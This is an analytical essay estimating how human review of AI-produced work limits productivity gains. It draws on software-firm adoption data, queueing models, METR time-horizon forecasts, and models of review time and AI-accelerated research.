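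An AI reviewer raises the ceiling only if people then spend less time on each item, and studies have mostly measured other things. Adams and colleagues report that the median time that changes at Meta spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35 percent lower with RADAR than with human reviewers, but most of that drop could be in waiting. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved 73.8 percent of an AI reviewer's comments, yet changes took longer to close. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took. Running the code ranked noticeably higher when an AI had written the change than when a person had, but rankings don't show whether total review time rose or fell. None of these studies timed people reviewing the same work with and without AI help, and a team would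 need those times to estimate R.

Lijo's search formula gives a rough estimate of how much human time AI reviewers can save. In his example, a reviewer who knows that 30 percent of drafts have an error should spend 17.8 minutes on each draft. Suppose AI reviewers first find and fix 56.7 percent of those errors, as Song's mixed pair did. The error rate falls to 13 percent and the best checking time to 13.6 minutes. The AI reviewers remove more than half the errors but save less than a quarter of the human time, because the person still has to search the whole draft for the rest.

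The saving shrinks further if the remaining errors are harder to find, which seems likely after two AI reviews. If a person takes 7 minutes on average to find such an error instead of 5, the best checking time is 16.8 minutes, only one minute less than without the AI. Even if the average stayed at 5 minutes, the AI reviewers would have to find 97 percent of the errors, bringing the error rate down to 0.85 percent, to make human checking unnecessary. A firm that wants to use Gan's m should therefore measure the share of human minutes its machines save, not the share of errors they catch.

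The largest savings may come from running AI reviewers earlier. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors run rounds of AI review before submitting a change, so that authors, rather than reviewers, deal with the comments. This could raise throughput even if it saves no human hours per item, as in the ten-person team whose makers prepared the drafts.

### Deciding what counts as correct

The machine checks were most reliable when something other than the AI, such as the old version of Bun, had already defined the correct result. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers miss real errors and object to correct work when they lack a fixed standard that a program can apply. The paper cites a 2025 study at a company where developers adopted 90.9 percent more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer worked from human-written specifications.

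Judging whether the specification is right takes a different kind of review, and developers appear to be spending more of their effort on it. In the Newman survey, 71 percent said their reviews had shifted toward concerns such as intent and design (14 percent disagreed), and 56 percent said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem (15 percent disagreed). Some of this shift is a benefit of AI clearing away small mistakes, but interviewees also described AI-written changes whose purpose was unclear.

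AI can help with these judgments too. In the AdaBoost project, Claude proposed the approach that led to the counterexample, after several of its earlier suggestions had failed. Wang still had to decide which suggestions to follow and check that the final theorem answered the question people had asked. People who want work done can delegate writing the specification, but they have to read it to know whether it matches what they want.

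Suppose six of the ten hours spent reviewing the market report go to comparing figures with their sources, and four to judging whether the conclusions follow and whether the report answers the client's question. A program that compares the figures reliably would make m equal to 0.6 and raise the ceiling from 4 to 10, or to 8 if each report also takes an hour to brief. To go further, the firm would have to turn some of the remaining judgment into rules, for example by listing the comparisons each client expects. If the list takes 40 hours to write and saves two hours of review per report, the firm recovers that time after 20 reports, provided the clients still want the same comparisons by then.

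## Checking the calculation against what software teams report

The market report is invented, but software teams keep records detailed enough to test the calculation on real work. AI agents now write much of the code, and the teams' tools log every change, who reviewed it and when it went into use. If human review limits output, the amount of code should grow faster than the amount of finished work, engineers should spend more time on review, and changes should wait longer for approval. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found all three in the records of several hundred firms. It is harder to tell how close those firms are to the limit.

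### Comparing firms before and after they adopt AI

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data combine code changes, calendars, staff lists, use of AI coding tools, and issues, which are the tickets teams use to track their tasks. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is running in the live product, so the number of resolved issues is a reasonable measure of throughput.

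A firm's output can grow for many reasons in the year it buys an AI tool. To isolate the tool's effect, Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm resolves 1,000 issues a month before it adopts AI agents and 1,200 afterwards, while firms without agents go from 1,000 to 1,080 over the same period. The adopter would probably have gained about 80 issues anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is the other 120, a rise of 12 percent. Because firms adopted at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet bought the tools and with firms that never did.

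This works only if early and late adopters would have followed similar paths without AI. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by noting that a software purchase has to get through security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and how long this takes probably has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption would fail if firms that expected a busy year rushed the purchase, because the estimated effect of AI would then include growth that would have happened anyway.

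A firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers barely use the tool. The estimates therefore measure the effect on the whole firm and understate the effect on engineers who use agents heavily.

### What changed in the November revision

The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper found that agents increased the amount of code, with no clear rise in finished work. They revised it on November 14 with five more months of data. The developer Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

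| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Code changes submitted for review | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for resolved issues exceeds the largest gain consistent with the August version's results. Better agents may explain part of the increase, since models improved a lot between March and August and firms had more time to learn to use them. But the set of firms also changed, as it had before. Jellyfish described a preliminary version with 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and the November version covers 720,542 engineers. If "borderline" means the 95 percent confidence interval just reaches zero, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 27 percent.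 Anyone who cites the study as proof that agents produce more code but no more software is relying on the older version.

The time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1 percent, and both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself took almost 60 percent longer. Reviewers also left 38.6 percent more comments per change. Four in five firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. This supports the premise that qualified reviewers are scarce, because a firm can hire an experienced engineer in a month, but that engineer still has to learn the system before reviewing changes to it well.

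Woodruff had argued two days earlier that when teams get much more code to review, most approve it without really reading it. He withdrew the claim after reading the revision. At these firms review became slower and more thorough, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. He still has doubts, because firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average and the study counts bug tickets but not outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the company began requiring senior approval for it.

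### Why approval times grow faster than the workload

Approval times can grow much faster than the number of changes because reviewers who are nearly fully booked have little spare time to catch up. Suppose changes reach a reviewer at random times, each takes S hours to review on average, and the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time available. The capacity condition from earlier says that u cannot exceed 1. In the simplest queueing model, a new change finds an average of u/(1 − u) changes ahead of it. Each of those takes S hours, and so does the new one, which makes the average time until approval

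S × u/(1 − u) + S = S / (1 − u)

If a review takes an hour, a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time returns a change after 5 hours on average. Just 12.5 percent more work makes the reviewer busy 90 percent of the time and doubles the average to 10 hours. At 95 percent, the average is 20 hours. The formula also holds for a reviewer who divides their time equally among all open changes. That may be closer to how people review code, and it would explain why the review itself lengthened about as much as the wait.

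*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how this can surprise a company. The first quarterly report after it adopts a coding assistant shows more code and more completed tickets, but six months later, review queues are longer and senior engineers spend more of their time correcting code that had looked fine.

As long as reviewers have some spare time, they eventually get to every change, so longer waits do not reduce throughput by themselves. But a firm with 35.7 percent more changes, each open for 56.1 percent longer, would have about 2.1 times as many changes open at any moment. Its engineers would then have more conflicting changes to reconcile, and would more often have to return to code they have stopped thinking about.

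The size of the delay gives a rough idea of how busy the reviewers were. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4 percent more labor into review. The number of changes rose by 35.7 percent, so each change took only about 6 percent more review labor, and longer reading explains little of the extra delay. If reviewers' available hours stayed the same, a rise from 43 to 61 percent busy would produce a delay of the reported size. If they had started at 60 percent, the same extra work would have made them 86 percent busy and tripled the approval time. Either the typical reviewer had plenty of slack, or firms made more time for review as the work arrived. Real teams are more complicated than this model, with several reviewers, urgent changes that jump the queue and authors who take days to reply, but a review process near its limit would have slowed by more than 56 percent.

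Meta seems to have come closer to the limit. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80 percent of the rise in changes per developer at Meta to AI agents, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting for review. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that automatically approves low-risk changes. At its peak, RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes a day.

The queue formula shows why this can help even if RADAR takes over only a small share of the work. Suppose a reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time and RADAR removes a tenth of the workload. The reviewer is now busy 85.5 percent of the time, and the average approval time falls from 20 hours to about 7. But the maximum amount of work the reviewer can handle rises by only 11 percent. A company that judges automated review by approval times can therefore greatly overestimate how much more work its people can handle.

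Adams and colleagues report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. They also warn that removing the easy changes from human review alters the queue for the rest. If the changes left for people take longer to review, part of the gain disappears.

### Other explanations for the gap

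Review may not explain the whole gap between 35.7 percent more changes and 13.7 percent more resolved issues. Each issue may now involve more or better work, which a count of issues doesn't measure. For the August version, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. That is good evidence that issues did not get larger, but the predictions probably wouldn't reflect better tests written with the time saved, or fixes to small problems that nobody had written a ticket for. The average resolved issue now comes with about 19 percent more changes. Some of these may be valuable extra work, and others may be repairs to earlier AI-written code.

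Another possibility is that the firms and people who adopt AI differ from those who don't. Platform Engineering (2026) reports Jellyfish's own analysis of 20 million code changes at 1,000 companies. Teams with high AI adoption completed about twice as many changes and finished each one 24 percent faster. Chen and Stratton, using the same company's data, found that approval got slower. These findings can both be true, because the time saved in writing code can outweigh the time added in approval. But the Jellyfish analysis compares heavy and lighter users of AI, and the heavy users may have been faster before they had it.

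The same problem affects reports that support the review bottleneck. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the analytics company Faros AI compared 1,255 teams and found that those with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more changes and completed 21 percent more tasks, but their reviews took 91 percent longer. Their average change was also 154 percent larger, so reviewers had more to read. Faros sells tools to the teams it studies, and its comparison doesn't separate AI's effect from other differences between the teams. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites similar figures from GitClear, another analytics company, which found that heavy AI users wrote about four times as much code but delivered about 12 percent more value. GitClear's Bill Harding says part of that 12 percent reflects stronger developers choosing to use AI.

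Surveys that ask people to name the bottleneck, such as the vendor-sponsored one that Kerner described, add little. Even if the sample is representative, the answers show only which limit people notice most. Teams that name review might finish no more work even if review took no time.

Some teams are held up by something other than review hours. Miller (2026), in *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development*, says that his open-source projects now mostly wait for automated tests. He used AI to expand the tests until one project had 46 sets of checks for each change and another had 32, and GitHub then began limiting how many could run at once. He now runs some tests on his own computers instead. This limit is easier to remove than a shortage of reviewers, because a team can buy more computing time.

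Other limits still depend on people. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, legal compliance and release procedures among the things that hold software back. It cites data from the testing company CircleCI on 28 million automated runs, which show heavy activity on code in progress but flat or falling activity on the main version. It also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, as saying that verification, code review and security now slow her team more than writing code does.

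These limits are hard to separate in studies of public code. *Writing vs shipping code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through several generations of AI tools. According to the summary in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), by the time developers had agents that work on their own, they were saving 180 percent more code updates, but the number of projects had risen by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Between an update and a release, people have to combine the code with everyone else's, review it, and decide when the product is ready. Any of these steps could account for the smaller rise in releases. Developers may also save their work more often when an agent is writing it.

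*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the work on a software product. If agents did all of that instantly and nothing else changed, output could rise to at most 1.3 to 1.5 times its current level. The remaining work would include review, debugging, meetings, documentation and working out what to build, so a team could halve its review time and still see only a modest gain.

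### How far these firms are from the ceiling

Chen and Stratton's estimates can be used to calculate a rough review ceiling. They found that coding labor fell by 22.7 percent while review labor rose by 43.4 percent. If the hours that engineers stopped spending on coding all went to review, then review must have taken 34 percent of the combined hours before agents arrived. That assumption is plausible because the August version found no sign that firms had cut staff, though its estimate for engineers was imprecise. The table shows what this means for a team that spends 1,000 hours on the two activities and used to resolve 100 issues in that time.

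| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding hours | 657 | 508 |
| Review hours | 343 | 492 |
| Issues resolved | 100 | 114 |
| Coding hours per issue | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Review hours per issue | 3.4 | 4.3 |

An issue used to take 10 hours (H = 10) and review now takes 4.3, so the review ceiling is 2.3. The team is working only 1.14 times as fast as before because its engineers still spend about half their time on each issue coding. If agents took over the remaining coding, the team could resolve about twice as many issues as now, even with no drop in review hours per issue, provided that everyone who codes can also review. Most reviewers already know the code they review, so some of the engineers who stopped coding might not be much help with reviewing, and the practical limit would then be lower.

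Review hours per issue rose by 26 percent, so a ceiling of 2.9, calculated from the old review time, would have been too high. Most of the increase came from the larger number of changes per issue, so timing the review of a single change would miss most of it. A forecast for a software team should therefore use review time measured after the team starts using agents, and count all the review that goes into one finished issue.

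If these firms had reached a ceiling, the number of resolved issues would have stopped rising even as agents improved. The estimate rose between the August and November versions, but the sample also changed, so this is a weak test. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that review absorbs part of the time agents save. Over the period Chen and Stratton studied, engineers moved a large amount of labor into review and finished only a little more work.

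The limit in their own forecast comes from a model. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, the model projects that software output will rise 57.8 percent by 2031 and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4 percent. The model allows for AI-written code needing more correction, which may be one reason it levels off below the 2.3 calculated from the labor figures. In both cases the result depends on an assumption about how fast people will review code, and data from firms still adopting agents cannot settle whether that assumption is right.

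Firms may also be using agents badly at first. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around the AI. A firm that has bought agents but kept its old review process could gain more later by changing that process. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for MIT Sloan, reports that the GitHub study's researchers also expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. Anthropic has an interest in its finding because it sells Claude, but the costs of reorganizing are a good reason not to treat 13.7 percent as the long-run gain.

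The transition could also make the gains look larger than they will be later. Engineers may accept a year of heavier review and then refuse to continue. More than half of the developers in the Newman survey already found review more draining than before AI. Many of today's reviewers know the code because they wrote it or worked on it by hand. As agents write more of it, fewer people will learn the code that way, and each review may take longer. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a 2025 study by the software research group DORA, which found that teams with more AI adoption delivered more but had less stable releases. Some of the extra output may therefore need repairs, which the same engineers will have to make.

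## What the limit does to forecasts of month-long AI tasks

In March 2025 METR researchers forecast that within five years AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. They estimated the 50 percent time horizons of successive AI systems and extended the trend (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). In a later METR note, one of the study's main researchers restated the forecast as a 50 percent horizon of 167 working hours, or one month, in 2030, and estimated a long-run doubling time of six to seven months.

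Progress since then has been faster. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on November 20, 2026, with tasks far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a work week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to a 167-hour work month takes 2.06 doublings, or 7.4 months, so the trend reaches month-long tasks in early July 2027.

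That date could easily be wrong by several months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since some people failed the tasks and nobody finished some of them. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are off by as much as people differ from one another. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, which puts the date anywhere from late February to mid-November 2027. The error may be larger on the new tasks, because most of their human times are estimates.

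Adding tasks can also change how fast the trend rises. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Even if progress slowed to the old pace of six to seven months per doubling, the trend would reach month-long tasks around the end of 2027, about two years early.

A different objection is that the doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that they are. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this steady rise continues up to month-long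 tasks, going from a week to a month should be neither unusually easy nor unusually hard.

Forecasters have missed in both directions this year. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The reported work week falls between her two guesses.

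### The grader that users do not have

METR can score its tasks, so it knows which half the AI completed. Someone who gives an AI a month of real work gets back a program that looks finished but has an even chance of being wrong, and has to review it to find out. If review takes 27 percent of the hours the work would take unaided, as on GDPval, reviewing a 160-hour task takes 43 hours. Since half the drafts fail, the reviewer spends 86 hours for each one the firm can use.

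The acceptance rate in actual use is probably below 50 percent. METR usually scores work automatically, for instance by running tests, and reports that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the work as a whole. If a third of the drafts that pass the tests fail a full review, the acceptance rate w drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and the best speedup at GDPval's review ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.2.

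The models are also weakest at work that has no automatic grader. The November update included a few tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's own staff to score. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. By Faisal's account, the best attempts, from Claude Opus 5.5, rated "borderline above the bar", and a year ago every model was clearly below it. A trend measured on checkable tasks therefore reflects the work where models progress fastest and human review matters least.

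Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its staff use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main result, that agents finish 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the 50 percent horizon on this work is roughly three hours, a month is 5.8 doublings away instead of two. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in August 2028.

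Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks AI is improving much more slowly on real work than METR's trend implies. He estimated that the task lengths at which agents should succeed 80 percent of the time, according to the trend, were 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The comparison is uncertain because he inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to bad requests. If more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible as stated, no AI can reach 80 percent at any length. The 46 percent figure doesn't depend on the inferred scores or the 80 percent threshold, and it is still a long way from a work week.

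### How review hours grow with the length of the task

GDPval's average task takes under seven hours, and nobody can assume that review takes the same share of a month. One way to write the uncertainty down is with an exponent, α:

review hours = 1.8 × (task length / 6.7 hours)^α

The 1.8 and 6.7 in the formula are GDPval's averages of 109 minutes to review a task and 404 minutes to do it, converted to hours. If α is 1, review time grows in proportion to the length of the task. If α is 0.5, it grows with the square root of the length, so a task four times as long takes twice as long to check. In the earlier table, the rows for a market report ten times as large correspond to α values of 0, 0.3, 1 and 2. The next table applies the formula to a 160-hour task, 24 times as long as GDPval's average, and assumes that half the drafts pass.

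| α | Review hours per draft | Review ceiling | Speedup, trying until a draft passes | Speedup, one try and then by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 88 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 18 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 43 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 | 81 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The same AI, with the same time horizon, can make month-long work nine times as fast or no faster, depending on α, which METR's trend does not include. The work takes as long with the AI as without it when α is just under 1.2.

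Again, the column for repeated tries assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If the AI instead always fails on the same half of the tasks, the person does half the work by hand, which limits the speedup to 2 however quick the review is.

AI seems to fail some tasks every time and others only some of the time. METR's older suite had 19 tasks estimated at more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Suppose month-long tasks follow that pattern, with an average success rate of 50 percent. The ten tasks in between would then succeed 55 percent of the time. A reviewer who stops after the best number of attempts gets a speedup of about 2.5 instead of 9 when α is 0.5, and 1.3 when α is 1. When α is 0.5, the five tasks that the AI never solves take up most of the remaining human time.

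The exponent α also determines how the speedup per task changes as horizons lengthen. Suppose a team always delegates the longest tasks that its AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. If α is 1, the speedup stays at 1.9 when the horizon goes from a month to a year. If α is 0.5, the speedup rises by 41 percent each time the horizon doubles. If α is 1.2, it falls by 13 percent with each doubling, and the team would do better to delegate shorter tasks.

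A firm can estimate its own exponent, α, from two groups of finished work. If items that take 8 hours unaided need 2 hours of review, and items that take 80 hours need 16, then review grows eightfold while the work grows tenfold, so α is log 8 / log 10, or about 0.9. The review has to be equally thorough in both groups, because the estimate will be too low if reviewers skim the long items.

The Bun rewrite took at most 264 hours of Sumner's time, compared with some 6,000 hours unaided, so the human share was far below GDPval's. A curve through the two points has an exponent of about 0.7, a rough figure for the favorable end. But the two are very different kinds of work, and the rewrite had a million ready-made checks. At the unfavorable end, a patent examiner's comparison of claims with references has an exponent of 2.

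### Liang's argument for proportional growth

The fullest argument for an exponent of 1 comes from Liang, whose model covers all the human effort in a task, including review. He treats a task as a sequence of E decisions. The AI can predict what the person wants for most of them, and the rest, a share ν, are novel, so the person has to state them. Checking, correcting and splitting up the work each take some further time per decision, which he writes as c_v, c_c and c_d. Adding the four gives

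human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Doubling the number of decisions doubles the human effort. A better AI lowers the numbers in the brackets, but human effort stays proportional to E. In this model, improving the AI therefore raises the limit on how much work it can deliver without making long tasks more attractive relative to short ones.

Liang supports the correction term by modeling an AI that drifts. Each decision adds a small random error, so the distance from the intended result grows with the square root of the number of decisions. If a typical error is 0.1 and the person can tolerate a total of 1, the AI reaches that limit after about 100 decisions. The person therefore has to step in about every 100 decisions, or ten times in a task of 1,000 decisions and a hundred times in one of 10,000.

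Liang also simulated the model, and the fitted exponents came out between 0.999 and 1.004. These are not measurements of real work. The simulation assigns a fixed average amount of human effort to each decision, so exponents close to 1 were almost inevitable, and he calls the proportionality "essentially bookkeeping". The simulation is more informative about the size of the coefficient. When 30 percent of decisions were novel, an AI that made fewer mistakes and caught 80 percent of the ones it made reduced human effort per decision by 57 percent.

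Everything then depends on the five assumptions, and Liang sets out what would break each.

| Assumption | What would break it | Effect on human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One high-level choice settles many smaller ones | Specification grows more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The AI gets some novel decisions partly right | Still proportional, with a smaller coefficient |
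| Checking requires inspecting the output | Tests or proofs do the checking | Checking can stay constant; specification still grows |
| People know what they want in advance | They find out as the work proceeds | Still at least proportional |
| The AI does not learn during the task | It picks up the person's preferences as it works | Specification grows with the logarithm of length |

Liang thinks the last is the most likely way for his model to fail. For software, the third deserves more attention, because tests like Bun's can already do much of the checking.

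The first assumption is doubtful too. Liang argues that with a hierarchy of decisions, specification would still grow almost in proportion to task length, but he doesn't say how close to proportional. He also concedes that his claim that effort is either proportional or constant, with nothing in between, is the prediction "most likely to be wrong".

His fourth assumption explains why long tasks may not benefit much from short instructions. He imagines asking an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request is one sentence and the result is easy to check, but the person may object to an app in a legal gray area, or one that collapses in its sixth month, and realize this only on seeing what the AI proposes. Longer projects bring up more of these objections, so the human effort may not stay constant.

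Even where tests do the checking, the other human hours still limit the speedup. Suppose α is 0.5 for review, and writing the specification takes 5 percent of the hours the task would need without AI. For a 160-hour task, the specification is 8 hours of work, which lowers the speedup with repeated tries from 9 to 6.2.

Cotra's account of long projects gives another reason to think that review time grows in proportion to project length. She doubts that many tasks are month-long in the way that fixing a single bug is an hour-long task. She thinks most large software projects are bundles of shorter tasks that different people could do in parallel. This makes it more likely that AI will manage month-long work soon, since an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could perhaps work through a project of any size. But checking every piece of such a project takes time in proportion to the number of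 pieces, plus time to check that they fit together. Cotra also guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack the wider context might take two months. If a person had to do that, the project could go at most three times faster, even before any review. She expects agents to take on much of this project management, because they are cheaper and more patient than people.

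### Checking the work every week

Reviewing the AI's work every week instead of at the end of the month can reduce the total review time. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, so that an AI with a 50 percent chance of completing 160 hours has an 84 percent chance of completing each 40-hour week. The reviewer checks each week's work before the next begins, and the AI redoes any week that fails. With proportional review, each check takes 10.8 hours, and each accepted week takes 12.8 hours of review on average, including checks of failed attempts. The month then takes 51 hours of review instead of 86, and the speedup rises from 1.9 to 3.1.

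The gain comes entirely from throwing away less work, since a failure wastes the review of one week's work instead of a month's. More frequent checks bring the speedup closer to its ceiling of 3.7, but they also take up more of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer needs an extra hour per check to remember where the project stands, weekly checks give a speedup of 2.9 and daily checks only 2.4.

Whether checkpoints help also depends on α.

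| α | One review at the end | Weekly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

If review time grows faster than the length of the work, a month-long project that isn't worth delegating with a single final review becomes twice as fast with weekly reviews. But if review time grows only with the square root of length, four weekly reviews take longer in total than one final review, so the team should wait until the end.

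The most doubtful assumption here is that risk is constant. The note for METR cites OpenAI's finding on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance coding jobs, that a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of success, though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need. If a week's work fails as often as a month's, the speedup stays at 1.9 even with weekly checks. A reviewer may also approve a flawed design in the first week and not discover the problem until the fourth, so that all four weeks of work have to be redone.

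METR's time horizons cannot settle this, because its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person. According to the same note, nobody knows whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets a manager's feedback along the way, or could do the whole job alone. The note also says that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more human work.

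### The cost of showing that review is unnecessary

A team could avoid this limit by showing that its AI is reliable enough to skip review. The note for METR suggests that some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, need a success rate of at least 98 percent to be worth automating. By the break-even rule for audits, a 2 percent error rate is the right threshold for skipping review if checking takes 43 hours and each error that escapes loses about 2,160 more hours of work than one caught in review. That is roughly a year of one person's work, which is not extreme for a month-long project that other work depends on.

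It takes 149 clean audits in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of drafts fail. At 43 hours each, that is 6,400 hours, or more than three years for one full-time reviewer. To finish within 3.6 months, before the horizon doubled again and a new model replaced the old one, a team would need eleven full-time reviewers. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent fail takes 299 audits and 12,900 hours. METR's author estimates that benchmarks would need a similar number of tasks, about 300 very different ones at each length, to measure a 99 percent horizon.

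The audits must also be nearly free of mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reject one good draft in fifty, even a perfect AI would have only a 5 percent chance of passing 149 audits in a row.

An AI that has just reached a one-month horizon would fail the audit at once, since half its drafts are wrong. If the risk of failure per hour of work is constant, 98 percent success on 160-hour tasks requires a 50 percent horizon of about 5,500 hours. That is 5.1 doublings beyond a month, or another 18 months at the current pace. The earliest start of a successful audit therefore moves from mid-2027 to about the beginning of 2029. Constant risk may be too optimistic an assumption at that level, because a few badly described tasks would keep the success rate below 98 percent permanently.

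### Which milestones move

The review ceiling affects forecasts of how much useful work AI will produce and how much human labor it will replace. People often derive these forecasts from the date when AI can complete month-long tasks half the time, as if the output and the labor replacement would come at the same time. The ceiling doesn't change that date unless slow review also delays the research that produces better models. METR could measure a one-month horizon in July 2027 even if no firm had found a way to check the AI's work.

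Suppose the milestone is a person using AI to deliver month-long tasks three times as fast as without it. With proportional review and one check at the end, that speedup requires 81 percent of drafts to pass. Under constant risk, reaching that pass rate requires a 50 percent horizon of about 520 hours, or 1.7 doublings beyond a month. The milestone would therefore arrive about six months after the horizon reaches a month, around the start of 2028 instead of July 2027. The table gives the delay for other speedups and exponents.

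| Speedup on 160-hour tasks | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months before | less than a month after | not reached |
| 3 times | 5 months before | 6 months after | not reached |
| 5 times | 3 months before | not reached | not reached |
| 10 times | 1 month after | not reached | not reached |

"Not reached" means that the speedup is above the ceiling, so no acceptance rate is high enough to reach it. The early dates in the first column are the most optimistic possible, because they assume that every new attempt has an independent chance of success. A team that reached a speedup of 3 five months early would review six drafts for each one it accepted.

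Weekly checks remove much of the delay. With proportional review, they give a speedup of 3.1 as soon as the horizon reaches a month. The threefold milestone would therefore arrive on time, but weekly checks don't help reach the fivefold milestone.

Each doubling of the horizon also adds less than the one before. With proportional review and a single check at the end, the speedup on month-long tasks is 1.9 at a horizon of 160 hours, 2.6 at 320, 3.1 at 640 and 3.4 at 1,280. By the formula, the speedup less than doubles over that range while the horizon grows eightfold, so a forecast that assumes the work AI replaces doubles with the horizon would be much too high.

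If the milestone is for AI to replace 90 percent of the human hours in month-long (160-hour) software tasks, people can spend at most 16 hours on each finished task, including time spent on drafts they reject. At GDPval's review ratio, they would spend 43 hours even if every draft passed. The date of the milestone depends on when people can cut review from 43 hours to 16, which nobody can predict by extrapolating METR's horizon.

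## What the limit does to forecasts of faster AI research

Many forecasts expect AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. If people still have to decide which experiments to run and which results to believe, their judgment limits that research the way checking limits the market report. The consequences would be wider, because slower research would also delay the better models that other forecasts count on. But the limit may also be looser, because researchers can sometimes make up for weak judgment with more experiments, for example by testing ten ideas instead of working out which one is best. Their progress depends on computing power as well as labor.

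### How far AI work can replace human judgment

Under Amdahl's law, no amount of extra AI work makes up for a missing hour of checking. Economists use a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let J be the amount of human judgment that goes into research and A the amount of all other research work, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. The human share, h, is the part of research value that came from judgment at that point. The elasticity of substitution, e, measures how easily A can replace J. Then

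research output = [h × J^((e − 1)/e) + (1 − h) × A^((e − 1)/e)]^(e/(e − 1))

Suppose h is 25 percent and e is 0.5, and AI multiplies A by a hundred while J stays at 1. The exponent (e − 1)/e is then −1, so the bracket comes to 0.25 + 0.75/100, or 0.2575, and output rises 3.9 times. That is the same speedup as for the market report with an AI a hundred times as fast as a person. Whenever e is below 1, the exponent on A is negative and the AI's term shrinks toward zero as A grows. Output therefore cannot exceed

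h^(e/(e − 1))

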